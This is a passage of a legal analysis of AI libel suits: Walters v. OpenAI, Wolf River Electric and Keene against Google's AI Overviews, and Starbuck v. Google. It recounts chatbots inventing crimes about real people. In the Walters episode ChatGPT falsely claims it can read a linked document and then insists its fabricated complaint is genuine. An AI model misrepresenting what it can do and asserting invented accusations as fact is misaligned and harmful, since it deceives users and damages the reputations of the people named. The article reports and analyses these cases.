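On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, sued Robert Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of it. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, had a press release about the suit and wanted a summary of the complaint. He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024).

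Riehl then opened a new chat and pasted in only the complaint's web address. The version he used could not open web pages, and he first received a reply explaining this and recommending a lawyer. When he entered the address again, the software produced a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. He asked once more whether it could read the document. It answered yes and identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from the SAF".

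Walters, a radio host, had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade and had never been the foundation's treasurer. ChatGPT produced a paragraph about Walters when Riehl asked for it, and then the whole complaint, with a false case number. By then the chat contained almost nothing real apart from Riehl's short questions and a web address that included the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint". The summary and the paragraph about Walters appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*.

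Riehl searched for news of the case and found none. The case number belonged to an unrelated suit. He called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and the supposed plaintiff, who told him the story was made up. Riehl went back to the chat and asked whether any of it was real, and the reply still described the document as "a genuine legal complaint". He published nothing. The next day he and Walters each entered the original prompts again and got a different invented lawsuit between other parties.

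### A drafting tool or a publisher?

OpenAI first tried to end the case by arguing that nobody had published anything. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023), OpenAI relied on its terms of use, under which the user owns the output, treats it as a draft and takes responsibility for publishing it. It argued that Riehl was therefore the author, and that giving an author his own draft does not communicate it to a third person. It compared ChatGPT to a word processor's spellchecker.

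They also cited *Murray v. ILG Technologies* (2020), in which exam software had wrongly reported to the Georgia Bar that some applicants had failed. The Bar had contracted to use the software, and a federal appeals court held that the report either was not a publication or was a communication within one organisation, which Georgia law does not treat as publication. Walters replied that communicating the libel to Riehl was enough for publication under Georgia law.

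Walters had the better arguments in this exchange. A spellchecker corrects the user's own words, but Riehl wrote none of the accusation. *Murray* is closer, since the software there did produce the false result, but the Bar had bought it to grade its own exam. A contract can settle whether OpenAI or Riehl owns a text, but it is hard to see why it should settle what either of them owes the person the text accuses. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), a New York University submission that supported neither side, pointed out that such people never had a chance to negotiate the terms.

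Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss the case on 11 January 2024. Her one-page *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (Cason, 2024) gave no reasons. Eugene Volokh presumed that she agreed with much of Walters's response. That is a reasonable guess, but Georgia judges may dismiss a case at that stage only if no facts the claimant could prove would entitle him to win, so she may simply have wanted to see the evidence.

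OpenAI tried again in November 2024 by moving for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. It now raised the publication argument only in its last footnote, where it told Cason that she did not need to decide it. On 19 May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds: the output did not communicate actual facts, Walters had not shown fault, and he had no damages to recover.

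### The reader in Riehl's position

A statement is libellous in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood this one. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, she thought such a reader would know that the software had displayed a warning that it could not open the link, and had given September 2021, well before the foundation sued, as the cutoff date for its knowledge. The reader would also know that OpenAI's terms warned of errors and, like Riehl, would have seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional" answers before. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the standard allows the reader "time for reflection", and Riehl had established within about ninety minutes that the story was untrue.

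Yaron Dori, a technology lawyer, reports that Cason also cited OpenAI's expert, who thought Riehl's "Prompt Engineering techniques" had contributed to the error. Those techniques amounted to entering a link several times.

Riehl's actual belief was a separate issue, because under Georgia law a statement is not defamatory if nobody who received it understood it that way. Cason found that Riehl had not believed the output. In Walters (2025), *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters's lawyer quoted testimony that suggests otherwise. Riehl had called the output "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". His business partner agreed that the accusations could be true. Riehl testified that he did not know they were false until he spoke to Gottlieb.

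The two accounts conflict less than the briefs suggest. Riehl saw immediately that the output did not describe the complaint he had linked to, but he testified that for a while he wondered whether the software had found a different, real lawsuit against his friend. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote, replying that no reasonable user would have read the output that way and that Walters had never pleaded the theory.

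A judge deciding on summary judgment must view the facts in the light most favourable to the other side, so Riehl's suspicion looks like a matter for a jury. Cason answered that a reasonable user like him would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". This seems to confuse wanting to check an accusation with disbelieving it. People usually check an accusation because they think it might be true, and Riehl apparently spent part of that afternoon suspecting a friend of theft. The harm was small and brief, which is a good reason to award little or nothing but a weaker one for holding that the sentence did not state a fact.

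### "I don't know if this is true or not, but…"

OpenAI also relied on a warning that every user saw under the text box: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Walters's lawyer answered that OpenAI was behaving like the neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" and then passes on the rumour.

Hedging a damaging accusation generally does not protect the speaker from libel liability. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) that a writer cannot escape liability for accusing someone of a crime by adding "I think". A Georgia court reached a similar result in 1999 about a speaker who insisted that he was not saying the plaintiffs were responsible for an atrocious act, when the rest of his words implied that they were. Volokh has argued that a newspaper likewise could not print that John Smith is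 a child molester and rely on a front-page notice that it sometimes makes mistakes.

OpenAI replied that a statement's meaning depends on its context, and courts do give weight to cautious language. Its lawyers cited rulings that protected statements phrased with "could" and "we believe", and one about an accounting audit that "should prove" fraud. Walters's lawyer argued that the defendant in each case had offered an opinion, a prediction or advice, whereas ChatGPT's output presented the embezzlement as fact with only a generic disclaimer.

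That is a good distinction. A hedge such as "we believe" shows how sure the speaker is about a particular claim. The disclaimer under the text box is the same whether the answer gives the capital of France or accuses a man of embezzlement, so readers learn that some answers are wrong but not which ones. A sensible reader would check the important answers, which is very different from reading them as fiction.

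OpenAI's better evidence was the specific warning, because software that has just output that it cannot open a document is a poor guide to what the document contains. Musser and colleagues accept that a reasonable user might have treated everything after the warning as made up if nothing had contradicted it. But the software went on to produce "Yes, I can read the document you provided", which withdrew the warning. They also point to OpenAI's marketing, which promoted a later model for its "greater accuracy", and argue that a disclaimer should be one factor among several.

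This seems right, and the ruling can be reconciled with it. Cason relied on the general warnings together with the failed link, the cutoff date and Riehl's own experience, so she did not have to decide whether the line under the text box would have been enough alone. Google's disclaimers in *Keene v. Google* raise a similar issue for search summaries. Eric Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog, that if such disclaimers are sufficient, "this litigation genre is moot".

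### The care a publisher would take

Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Georgia law requires even a private claimant to prove at least negligence. It judges a publisher's care against the skill and experience normal in its profession, which usually takes an expert to establish. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that all the major language models produce errors like this one, that nobody could predict and prevent every such error, and that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce them. Walters offered no expert and did not try to rebut White's evidence.

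He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the model made things up. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault. A developer would have to pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", and so could not operate a language model.

The judge was right to reject the argument that releasing a model known to make errors is negligent in itself. Every newspaper publisher knows that the paper will print some false statements next year, and nobody thinks that publishing it is therefore negligent. *Gertz*, the 1974 ruling on private claimants, also forbids states to impose liability without fault. But a claimant could argue more narrowly that the company was negligent to release the model without a particular precaution that it could have taken.

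Musser and colleagues describe how this might work. They borrow first from product liability, where a claimant alleging a defective design has to identify a safer alternative that was feasible and marketable at the time. For the period after release, they borrow from the law on employers who supervise their staff badly. A company can add filters, for instance, as OpenAI did after Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT falsely described him as convicted of bribery. A claimant would have to show which measure the company failed to take and that it would have stopped the statement.

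In Walters's case, the natural candidate is ChatGPT's first reply. If ChatGPT had refused every time Riehl entered a link it could not open, it would not have made the accusation. An expert for Walters would have had to address questions such as whether OpenAI could have made that refusal reliable in the spring of 2023. Musser and colleagues, writing before the ruling, thought it unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the output.

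Goldman has a different worry about industry standards. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its industry's standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Claimants face a further problem because a whole industry can be careless at once, so proof that OpenAI led its competitors in reducing errors does not show that the competitors were taking reasonable care.

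Cason wrote that Walters had no evidence of what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done, but that phrase was not a ruling that OpenAI was a publisher. Georgia courts use a publisher's conduct as the measure of negligence in libel cases generally, and OpenAI itself proposed the test in its brief, while denying in the last footnote that it had published anything. Because the claim failed anyway, she could apply the standard without deciding whether the company was a publisher.

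The phrase does have some value for later claimants. Cason examined how OpenAI had trained its models and warned its users, which concerns a company's care in producing statements, whereas for a bookshop she would have asked what it knew. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers the case from the perspective of English law and still counts who the publisher is among the hardest open questions.

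### A controversy that nobody was having

Cason held that Walters was in any case a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters said his radio programme drew 1.2 million listeners in each fifteen-minute segment, and he called himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights" on its website.

Walters objected that the controversy that makes someone a limited-purpose public figure has to exist before the libel. Nobody had been arguing about embezzlement at the Second Amendment Foundation until ChatGPT produced the accusation, so OpenAI's own product had created the only controversy. His lawyer drew a comparison with the Enron scandal, which was about fraud, although Enron's business was trading energy. OpenAI defined the controversy much more broadly, as the advocacy of gun-rights organisations, and argued that an accusation of embezzlement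 would affect how far the public trusted an advocate.

The choice between these definitions will matter in many chatbot cases, because an invented accusation is rarely part of an existing debate. Most people whom a chatbot falsely accuses will count as private figures if judges define the controversy by the accusation, but if judges define it by the claimant's field, a local activist may have to prove actual malice over an accusation no one had made before. Georgia courts have treated a single interview as enough to make someone a public figure on a topic.

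On actual malice, both sides relied on the warnings. Walters said it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was spreading falsehoods, since OpenAI constantly told users so and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". OpenAI replied that the knowledge has to concern the particular statement, and that no one at the company had seen this one before Riehl did. It also argued that a claimant must identify a specific employee who acted with malice. Walters's lawyer objected that a company could then escape liability by making sure no human was involved.

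Cason found no actual malice, citing OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and to warn users about them. She applied the established rule that knowing mistakes happen does not amount to recklessness about a particular one. Goldman reads her as implying that steps against hallucination always rule out actual malice, which would go too far, because a company can work hard to reduce errors in general and still ignore one that somebody has reported. Musser and colleagues would allow a finding of actual malice where a company receives credible notice that its model keeps repeating a specific falsehood, could filter it out, and does nothing. A Delaware court has since had to consider *Walters* in *Starbuck v. Google*, where the claimant says he did complain.

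### No harm, and no request for a correction

Walters could not recover damages, partly because he had not told OpenAI about the falsehood before he sued, though his own testimony hurt him more. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him to confirm that he was not claiming to have been harmed, he answered, "That is correct." He had also sent friends messages celebrating the "massive publicity" the suit had brought him.

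That left presumed damages, which Walters claimed because the output accused him of a crime. Cason held that Walters's admission had rebutted the presumption. She added that he would have needed to prove actual malice, because the accusation involved a matter of public concern. Walters had argued that an invented accusation shown to a single subscriber did not, citing *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), where five subscribers had received a false credit report.

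Punitive damages failed for the same lack of malice and because Walters had not asked for a correction or retraction before suing, as Georgia requires. His lawyer said that asking would have been futile. The only reader already knew the truth, and OpenAI could not retract in a later chat what its software had produced in an earlier one.

He had a point about Riehl. A newspaper's retraction is meant to reach people who read the original, and here there was no one left to reach. But a request could have told OpenAI about the accusation so that it could keep the model from producing it for other users, as it had done for Hood. If the accusation had come up again, Walters would also have had evidence that the company knew about it. Neither Walters nor Riehl managed to reproduce it.

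### The next reader

It mattered that Riehl was the only reader because he had the real complaint, knew that Walters had never handled the foundation's money, and could call the man who was supposedly suing. Having only one reader did not defeat the claim by itself.

Suppose instead that a prospective patient asks a chatbot about Daniel Marsh, the imaginary dentist in Duluth, and reads that he billed insurers for work he never did. She has no court papers or inside knowledge, and little reason to spend ninety minutes investigating. She books with another dentist, and Marsh never finds out why. Under Cason's test, a court would consider how a reasonable reader in her position would understand the sentence. Because she lacks Riehl's advantages, OpenAI's argument would rest mostly on the standing disclaimer.

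The software has changed too. Two of the facts that counted against Walters were that the 2023 version of ChatGPT could not use the internet and that its knowledge ended in 2021. A company whose chatbot searches the web and links to its sources could not rely on those facts. Tedone thinks the outcome "difficult to dispute" on its facts under American law, but expects that as users come to trust these systems, it will become harder to assume that they do not take the output as fact.

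Goldman thinks Walters should never have sued, and should certainly have dropped the case once he admitted he had suffered no damage, so Goldman finds only limited lessons in it. An essay published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, in June 2025 defended the ruling as good public policy because it rewards companies that warn users and reduce errors. The point about reducing errors is persuasive, but warnings are easy to display, and a court that gives them too much credit leaves a company with less reason to fix its errors.

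Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, said after the ruling that he and his client were "considering our options", according to the ABA Journal. No appeal is known, and Tedone's review of the case a year later does not mention one. Cason's order is therefore one trial judge's decision, which other courts may cite but do not have to follow.

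## Wolf River Electric and Keene v. Google: false search summaries in American courts

Fred Riehl read the false accusation against Mark Walters alone, in a chat he had opened himself. Since May 2024, Google has shown generated summaries called AI Overviews above its ordinary search results, to people who only wanted to look something up. Two American libel suits concern these summaries. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued over a false claim that the state's attorney general had taken it to court. James Keene, an author, sued in Illinois over a false claim that he was serving a life sentence for murder.

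### From a query to a summary

Google's software runs the query as an ordinary search. For many queries, it then feeds text from some of the matching pages to Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini writes a short answer by predicting likely text, as a chatbot does, but with the retrieved passages as part of its input. The software attaches links to some of the pages and puts the answer above the usual results.

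The links show only that the software associated those pages with the answer, although they make it look as if someone had confirmed that the pages support it. A search for a company's name plus the word "lawsuit" turns up pages about lawsuits, some of them against other companies.

Retrieval can also make an error last. Walters and Riehl could not reproduce ChatGPT's accusation a day later. But when a search keeps returning the same pages, the model receives the same misleading mixture each time and may well repeat the false claim, in varying words, for months. Many more readers then see the claim, though its subject also has time to take screenshots and find witnesses.

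Before AI Overviews, a search engine mostly sent readers to other people's pages. Nagel-Bennett (2024) explains in *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* that if a search for someone's name brings up a link to a libellous blog post, that person can sue the blog's publisher but not Google, because Section 230 protects the link. Readers also see whose page a link leads to before deciding whether to trust it.

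Many readers now seem to stop at the summary. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) reports that Pew Research examined browsing data from hundreds of users, who clicked on an ordinary result about 15% of the time without an AI Overview and about 8% of the time with one. Overviews may not account for the whole drop, since Google may show them more often for simple questions that need no click. Still, the drop is consistent with Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), which describes a shift from a list of links to one synthesized answer.

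### The wrong solar company

Justin Nielsen founded Wolf River with three friends in 2014, and it grew into Minnesota's largest solar contractor. Around 2 September 2024 its employees found an Overview that described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The suit was supposedly over high-pressure selling, hidden fees and misleading claims about savings. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River, though in April 2022 he had sued four other solar sales companies and several lenders.

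The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) goes through Google's links one by one. Two, the attorney general's announcement and a KROC News report, covered the 2022 lawsuit but did not mention Wolf River. The opening paragraph of Google's summary also linked to a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees for home solar systems and a customer review on Angie's List. Neither reported that the attorney general had sued the company.

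One of the links further down in Google's summary led to a Better Business Bureau review of Wolf River, so PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* can't be right that no cited source mentioned the company. The software probably combined some material about Wolf River with a lawsuit against other firms. This matters for the defence because Google can attribute to customers any part of the summary that it can trace to what they wrote.

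The false claim varied from search to search. In one Overview, the lawsuit dated from 2022; in another, Attorney General Keith Ellison filed it in March 2024. A search that included the word "settlement" produced an Overview that listed Wolf River among several "solar lending companies" the state had sued, although Wolf River does not lend money. An ordinary customer sees only one version and would not notice the inconsistencies that would have raised suspicion in anyone who compared them.

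When someone typed the company's name, Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" or "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement", so customers did not need to think of searching for a lawsuit themselves. Google says these predictions reflect searches that other people have made. If so, people who read the false claim may have searched for more about it, and their searches may have prompted others to do the same. Only Google's records could show whether this happened. Either way, the suggestions make it harder for Google to argue that a reader went looking for damaging information about the company.

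Some of the summaries also advised readers to file a complaint with the attorney general's office. According to PPC Land, Wolf River alleges that several customers filed one.

### Three contracts and $24.7 million

Late in 2024, Wolf River's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancellations and asked the customers why. The customers said they had found a settlement with the attorney general on Google, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The complaint gives more specific examples from March 2025. On 3 March a customer cancelled a $39,680 solar system and mentioned the lawsuits he had found. Two days later another customer ended a $150,000 contract, even though Wolf River's chief executive had assured him that Google's claims were false. On 11 March a non-profit organisation said it was "pulling the plug" on projects worth $174,044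 because of lawsuits with the attorney general's office.

Those three contracts account for about $364,000 of the $388,000 in terminated contracts that Wolf River cites in its complaint. Unlike Walters, who had no evidence of harm, Wolf River has customers who believed the text and gave it as their reason for cancelling.

The company's total claims are far larger. In a letter accompanying the complaint, it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The three contracts do not prove even the 2024 figure, and they ended in 2025. Most people who read the summary and chose another installer would never have contacted Wolf River, so the company will have to estimate its lost sales from what it would otherwise have expected to sell. Google can argue that interest rates, competitors or genuine bad reviews explain part of the shortfall.

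Wolf River's chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, told the New York Times that competitors had used the false claim in sales meetings, and he had found Reddit posts that repeated it. One called the company a "possible devil corp". A court would have to decide whether Google should pay for the damage done by people who repeated its summary. Google could argue that it shouldn't pay for sales lost to competitors who knew the claim was false and chose to use it anyway.

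Wolf River's letter also made a weaker claim, for presumed damages, which need no proof of particular losses. *Gertz* rules out such damages for a claimant who proves only negligence, at least when the statement concerns a matter of public interest, and a state lawsuit over consumer fraud is surely such a matter. Walters tried to avoid this rule by stressing that only one subscriber had seen the accusation. Wolf River can hardly argue the same, because anyone with a browser could see the summary. That wide circulation makes its losses plausible but also makes presumed damages harder to get.

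### What Google could have done

Eugene Volokh thinks the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private figure with evidence of real losses (*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, The Volokh Conspiracy). A private figure has to show only that Google was negligent. Selling solar panels to the public does not usually make a business a public figure, though Google might argue that the state's largest solar contractor is one in its own field, much as Judge Cason treated Walters as a public figure on gun rights. Walters, however, had entered a public debate. Four of Wolf River's officers also joined the suit because some Overviews named them, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

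Walters failed to show even negligence, as Loeb & Loeb note, and Google will certainly cite that ruling. Wolf River needs to identify a reasonable step Google could have taken that would have prevented the false claim. One promising candidate is for the software to check, before showing an accusation, that a page it cites for the accusation names the accused. The attorney general's announcement does not name Wolf River, so it would not have passed that check.

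A filter that looked for exact names would suppress some true statements, because companies trade under several names. The KROC report lists Brio Energy as "also known as" Pure Solar Energy, and Wolf River's legal name is LTL LED, LLC. The filter would also have to connect each accusation to the right page, because the software had cited at least one page that did concern Wolf River. Expert witnesses would need to address whether Google could have built a reliable version by September 2024. Walters lost partly because he had no expert witness.

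As a blunter precaution, Google could show no Overview when someone searches for a small company's name together with a word such as "lawsuit". Malwarebytes points out that Overviews are an extra feature and not essential to search. Without one, the user still gets the ordinary results, including any true report of a lawsuit. Cason's worry that liability for every mistake would make language models impossible to operate applies much less here, because Google could withhold the summary for a risky query and keep running both its model and its search engine.

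Google's main public defence has been that it responded promptly. Its spokesman, José Castañeda, acknowledged that mistakes happen with new technology and said that Google "acted quickly to fix it" after learning of the problem. Wolf River says that its attempts to use Google's correction tools failed. Around 10 November 2025, eight months after the company sued, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim that the attorney general was suing it. Google may have fixed the searches it knew about and missed this one, which used "complaint" instead of "lawsuit". If so, a jury would have to decide whether a careful company would have tested such an obvious variation.

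Google can also rely on its disclaimer, although it was poorly worded and placed. Some of the Overviews carried a notice that generative AI is experimental and that users should consult a professional for legal advice. According to PPC Land, readers could see it only after clicking "Show more". Wolf River argues that a notice about legal advice gives readers no reason to doubt that a lawsuit exists.

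Google can in principle still invoke Section 230. The defence would be weak for the supposed state lawsuit against Wolf River, since none of the cited pages reports one, but stronger for sentences that fairly repeat customers' reviews. Wolf River has prepared for this by pleading defamation by implication alongside ordinary defamation. Under that theory, a defendant can be liable for arranging individually accurate statements so that they give a false impression, and Google would have arranged the statements in its summary.

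### Back to state court

No court has considered any of these arguments yet, because the parties spent seven months disputing which court should hear them. A company sued in another state's courts can usually move the case to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake. Large corporations often prefer federal court, partly to avoid local sympathy for the claimant and partly because federal judges are reputed to dismiss cases more readily.

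A defendant has thirty days to move a case from state to federal court after receiving the first document that shows the case qualifies. Wolf River delivered its complaint to Google on 14 March 2025, with a letter claiming $24.7 million. Google filed its notice of removal on 9 June, six days after Wolf River estimated its damages at $110 million or more. Google relied on *Gibson v. Clean Harbors*, a 2016 appeals ruling that a letter recommending a $6.5 million settlement was too ambiguous to start the thirty-day period. Judge Jeffrey Bryan found no ambiguity in Wolf River's letter, which stated that the company had already "suffered $24.7 million in damages". On 9 January 2026 he sent the case back to the state court in Ramsey County, Minnesota.

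No ruling on the merits is known to have followed, and there may never be one. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, expects companies to settle any AI libel suit in which they look vulnerable, since a verdict could prompt many more. If she is right, the strongest suits are the least likely to set a precedent. Volokh's running list of these cases, Reason's *Large Libel Models*, had reached nine American suits by 2026.

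### How often the summaries are wrong

About 10 percent of AI Overviews are inaccurate, according to an analysis cited in *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. A study mentioned in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) found that Overviews regularly contained errors and facts that their cited sources did not support. An unsupported statement can still be true if the model learned the fact in training and the software attached an unhelpful link. The danger for libel is a false statement with links that seem to confirm it.

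An overall error rate depends heavily on what the testers ask. Questions about capital cities or film stars should produce few mistakes, because the answers appear on many web pages. A local contractor with a handful of reviews is a much harder subject, so the 10 percent figure could be far too low for such people and businesses. The figure also includes harmless errors, such as a wrong date, so nobody can use it to estimate how many Overviews are libellous.

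The figure may matter more for the disclaimer defence than for negligence. Google argues that users know these summaries can be wrong, but a reader who gets nine correct answers in ten has good reason to believe the next one, especially when it comes with links. If the summaries were usually wrong, nobody would cancel a contract because of them. Making them more accurate helps Google argue that it took care, but makes it harder to argue that readers do not take them seriously.

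### James Keene's life sentence

Keene is an author and television producer. Apple TV's miniseries *Black Bird* dramatises his work for the FBI, which recruited him in prison to befriend a suspected serial killer. Pages about Keene therefore tend to discuss another man's alleged murders, which is probably how the confusion began. He alleges that between 24 and 30 May 2025 Google's Overviews stated that he was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. The Wikipedia article contained no such statement. When a search asked about his net worth, Google's software gave the answer that his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth".

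Keene sued in a state court in Cook County, Illinois, and in September 2025 the case moved to the federal court in Chicago as *Keene v. Google LLC*, number 1:25-cv-11431. Google asked Judge Thomas Durkin to dismiss it. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that, in a brief of 12 January 2026, Google's lawyers argued that ordinary users would not think Overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers attached to them. The lawyers pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described Overviews as starting points for research.

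This argument is harder for Google to make than it was for OpenAI. Riehl had a specific warning and inside knowledge, while somebody who searches for Keene sees at most a general notice, next to a statement that attributes the life sentence to Wikipedia. Naming a source usually persuades readers that they don't need to check it, though Google can fairly say that the reader could check Wikipedia with one click, which Riehl could not do from ChatGPT in 2023.

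Durkin let part of the case go ahead in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on a site that covers AI lawsuits, he held that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Google could not get the claim dismissed by relying on a disclaimer that readers may never have seen. The ruling leaves open whether a disclaimer would defeat the claim if Google proves that one appeared. A jury, or Durkin once the parties have exchanged evidence, will have to consider what each reader saw.

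Keene has a heavier burden than Wolf River on fault because Durkin treated him as a limited-purpose public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Keene says he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised to him and blamed an unknown error by its AI. Since the claim survived, Durkin presumably thought these allegations sufficient for now, but Keene still has to prove them.

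If Keene proves actual malice, he can seek presumed and punitive damages without documenting a lost contract. Wolf River faces an easier standard of fault but must prove its losses.

### The amended complaint

On 14 October 2026 Keene filed a new version of his complaint. It leaves out an exhibit and related allegations that Keene says Judge Durkin had dismissed on Google's motion. Bot Mutiny could not confirm exactly what Durkin had dismissed. A statement of 27 June 2025 remains in the case, and Keene has added several from 2026.

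The timing of each statement matters because actual malice depends on what the defendant knew when it published. An Overview shown on 24 May 2025 came before Keene's first complaint, so his messages cannot prove that Google knew it was false. But he alleges that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he complained, an Overview again stated that he was serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. This nearly repeats the falsehood Google had allegedly apologised for, and is probably his best evidence of recklessness if he can show that the people responsible for Overviews knew about his complaints.

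The other additions are more doubtful. Overviews allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on 27 September. The next day, one described a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says that he never sold guns, was never charged with a weapons offence, and was never a "kingpin".

Keene did go to prison, however, and American libel law generally excuses small inaccuracies if the damaging core of a statement is true. Google can argue that "kingpin" is an exaggeration and not a separate factual claim. The claim about guns is harder to excuse, because a weapons offence is a distinct and serious crime. But Keene's reported complaints to Google in 2025 were about the life sentence and the murders, and Google could know those claims were false without knowing that a later claim about guns was false too.

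The amount he is seeking is unclear. The first page of the amended complaint gives it as at least $2,500,000, but later passages give it as "$250.000.000", with full stops in place of commas. In November 2025 the two sides estimated that a trial would take about a week, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

Google had not responded to the new complaint by 15 October 2026. Its reported arguments in the case concern whether readers would take the text as fact, and none depend on somebody else having written the Overviews. If Google again asks Durkin to dismiss, it will most likely target the statements about drugs and guns.

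## Starbuck v. Google: what a company knows after it has been told

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two technology companies over false accusations their chatbots generated. He sued Meta first. In August 2024, while he was campaigning against the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, an unhappy dealership attacked him by posting a screenshot from Meta's chatbot, Fortune reported. The chatbot had falsely placed him in the riot at the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021. He sued in the Delaware Superior Court in April 2025, and the parties settled that August with no known ruling. Meta also hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to techyes.

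Starbuck sued Google in the same court on 22 October 2025, for more than $15 million. Google did not settle, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She considered the effect of prior complaints, an issue that did not arise in *Walters* because Walters had not complained to OpenAI before he sued. Starbuck says he had been complaining to Google for almost two years.

### From a post on X to a lawyer's letter

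The dispute began on 13 December 2023, when Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and citing articles, videos and books that did not exist. It had also generated arguments for executing him. That day he asked for a correction on X, tagging Google, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its chief scientist Jeff Dean. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard early and knew two of the engineers behind it, contacted him, and he emailed her the details.

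Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, in February 2024. On 22 February Starbuck posted again and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director who worked on Bard. Krawczyk then began to follow him on X, which Starbuck treats as proof that the message arrived. Two days later, the day after she resigned, Sonnenberg wrote, "Sorry I couldn't help you with this, Robby. I tried."

Starbuck's complaint gives no dated example of a false output from the next seventeen months, but Adams inferred in Starbuck's favour that the problem had continued. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025 and formally served at least some of this correspondence. Google's legal support team confirmed receiving it.

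Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs. The first five date from 14 August 2025, two days after the second letter, and the last from 17 October. The outputs falsely stated, among other things, that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had joined the Capitol riot, and that he had shot a man in the leg over a parking space in Nashville. Google does not contend that any of these statements is true. Many of the outputs cited invented sources, including a *Wall Street Journal* article attributed to a real reporter. Starbuck attributes the outputs up to 21 August to Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, and most of the later ones to Gemini.

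Google's public response hardly addressed these outputs. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes or paraphrases its spokesman as saying that most of the claims concerned Bard's hallucinations, which he said Google had dealt with in 2023, and that a creative enough user can get a misleading answer out of any chatbot. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* also reports the second remark. But none of the 22 outputs came from Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) makes the same mistake when it describes the ruling as one about Bard. Starbuck uses Bard's answers only to show what Google knew by the time Gemma and Gemini generated theirs.

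### Delaware's low bar

Google moved to dismiss the suit in November 2025. At that stage a Delaware judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, draws every reasonable inference in his favour, and dismisses the claim only if the claimant could not win on any reasonable reading of those allegations. Adams described the test as whether success is possible, not whether it is probable. Federal courts apply a stricter test, under which a claim must be plausible.

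Google argued that libel claimants should have to meet a higher standard, since even a weak suit can discourage speech while it is pending. The judge traced that idea through two Delaware decisions to federal cases, the main one about summary judgment, and found no Delaware authority that had raised the standard. Six days after the ruling, Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discussed it for the Hoover Institution, including Delaware's unusually permissive rules. Under those rules, nearly every holding in the opinion means only that Starbuck might be able to prove the point later.

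### Who read the answers

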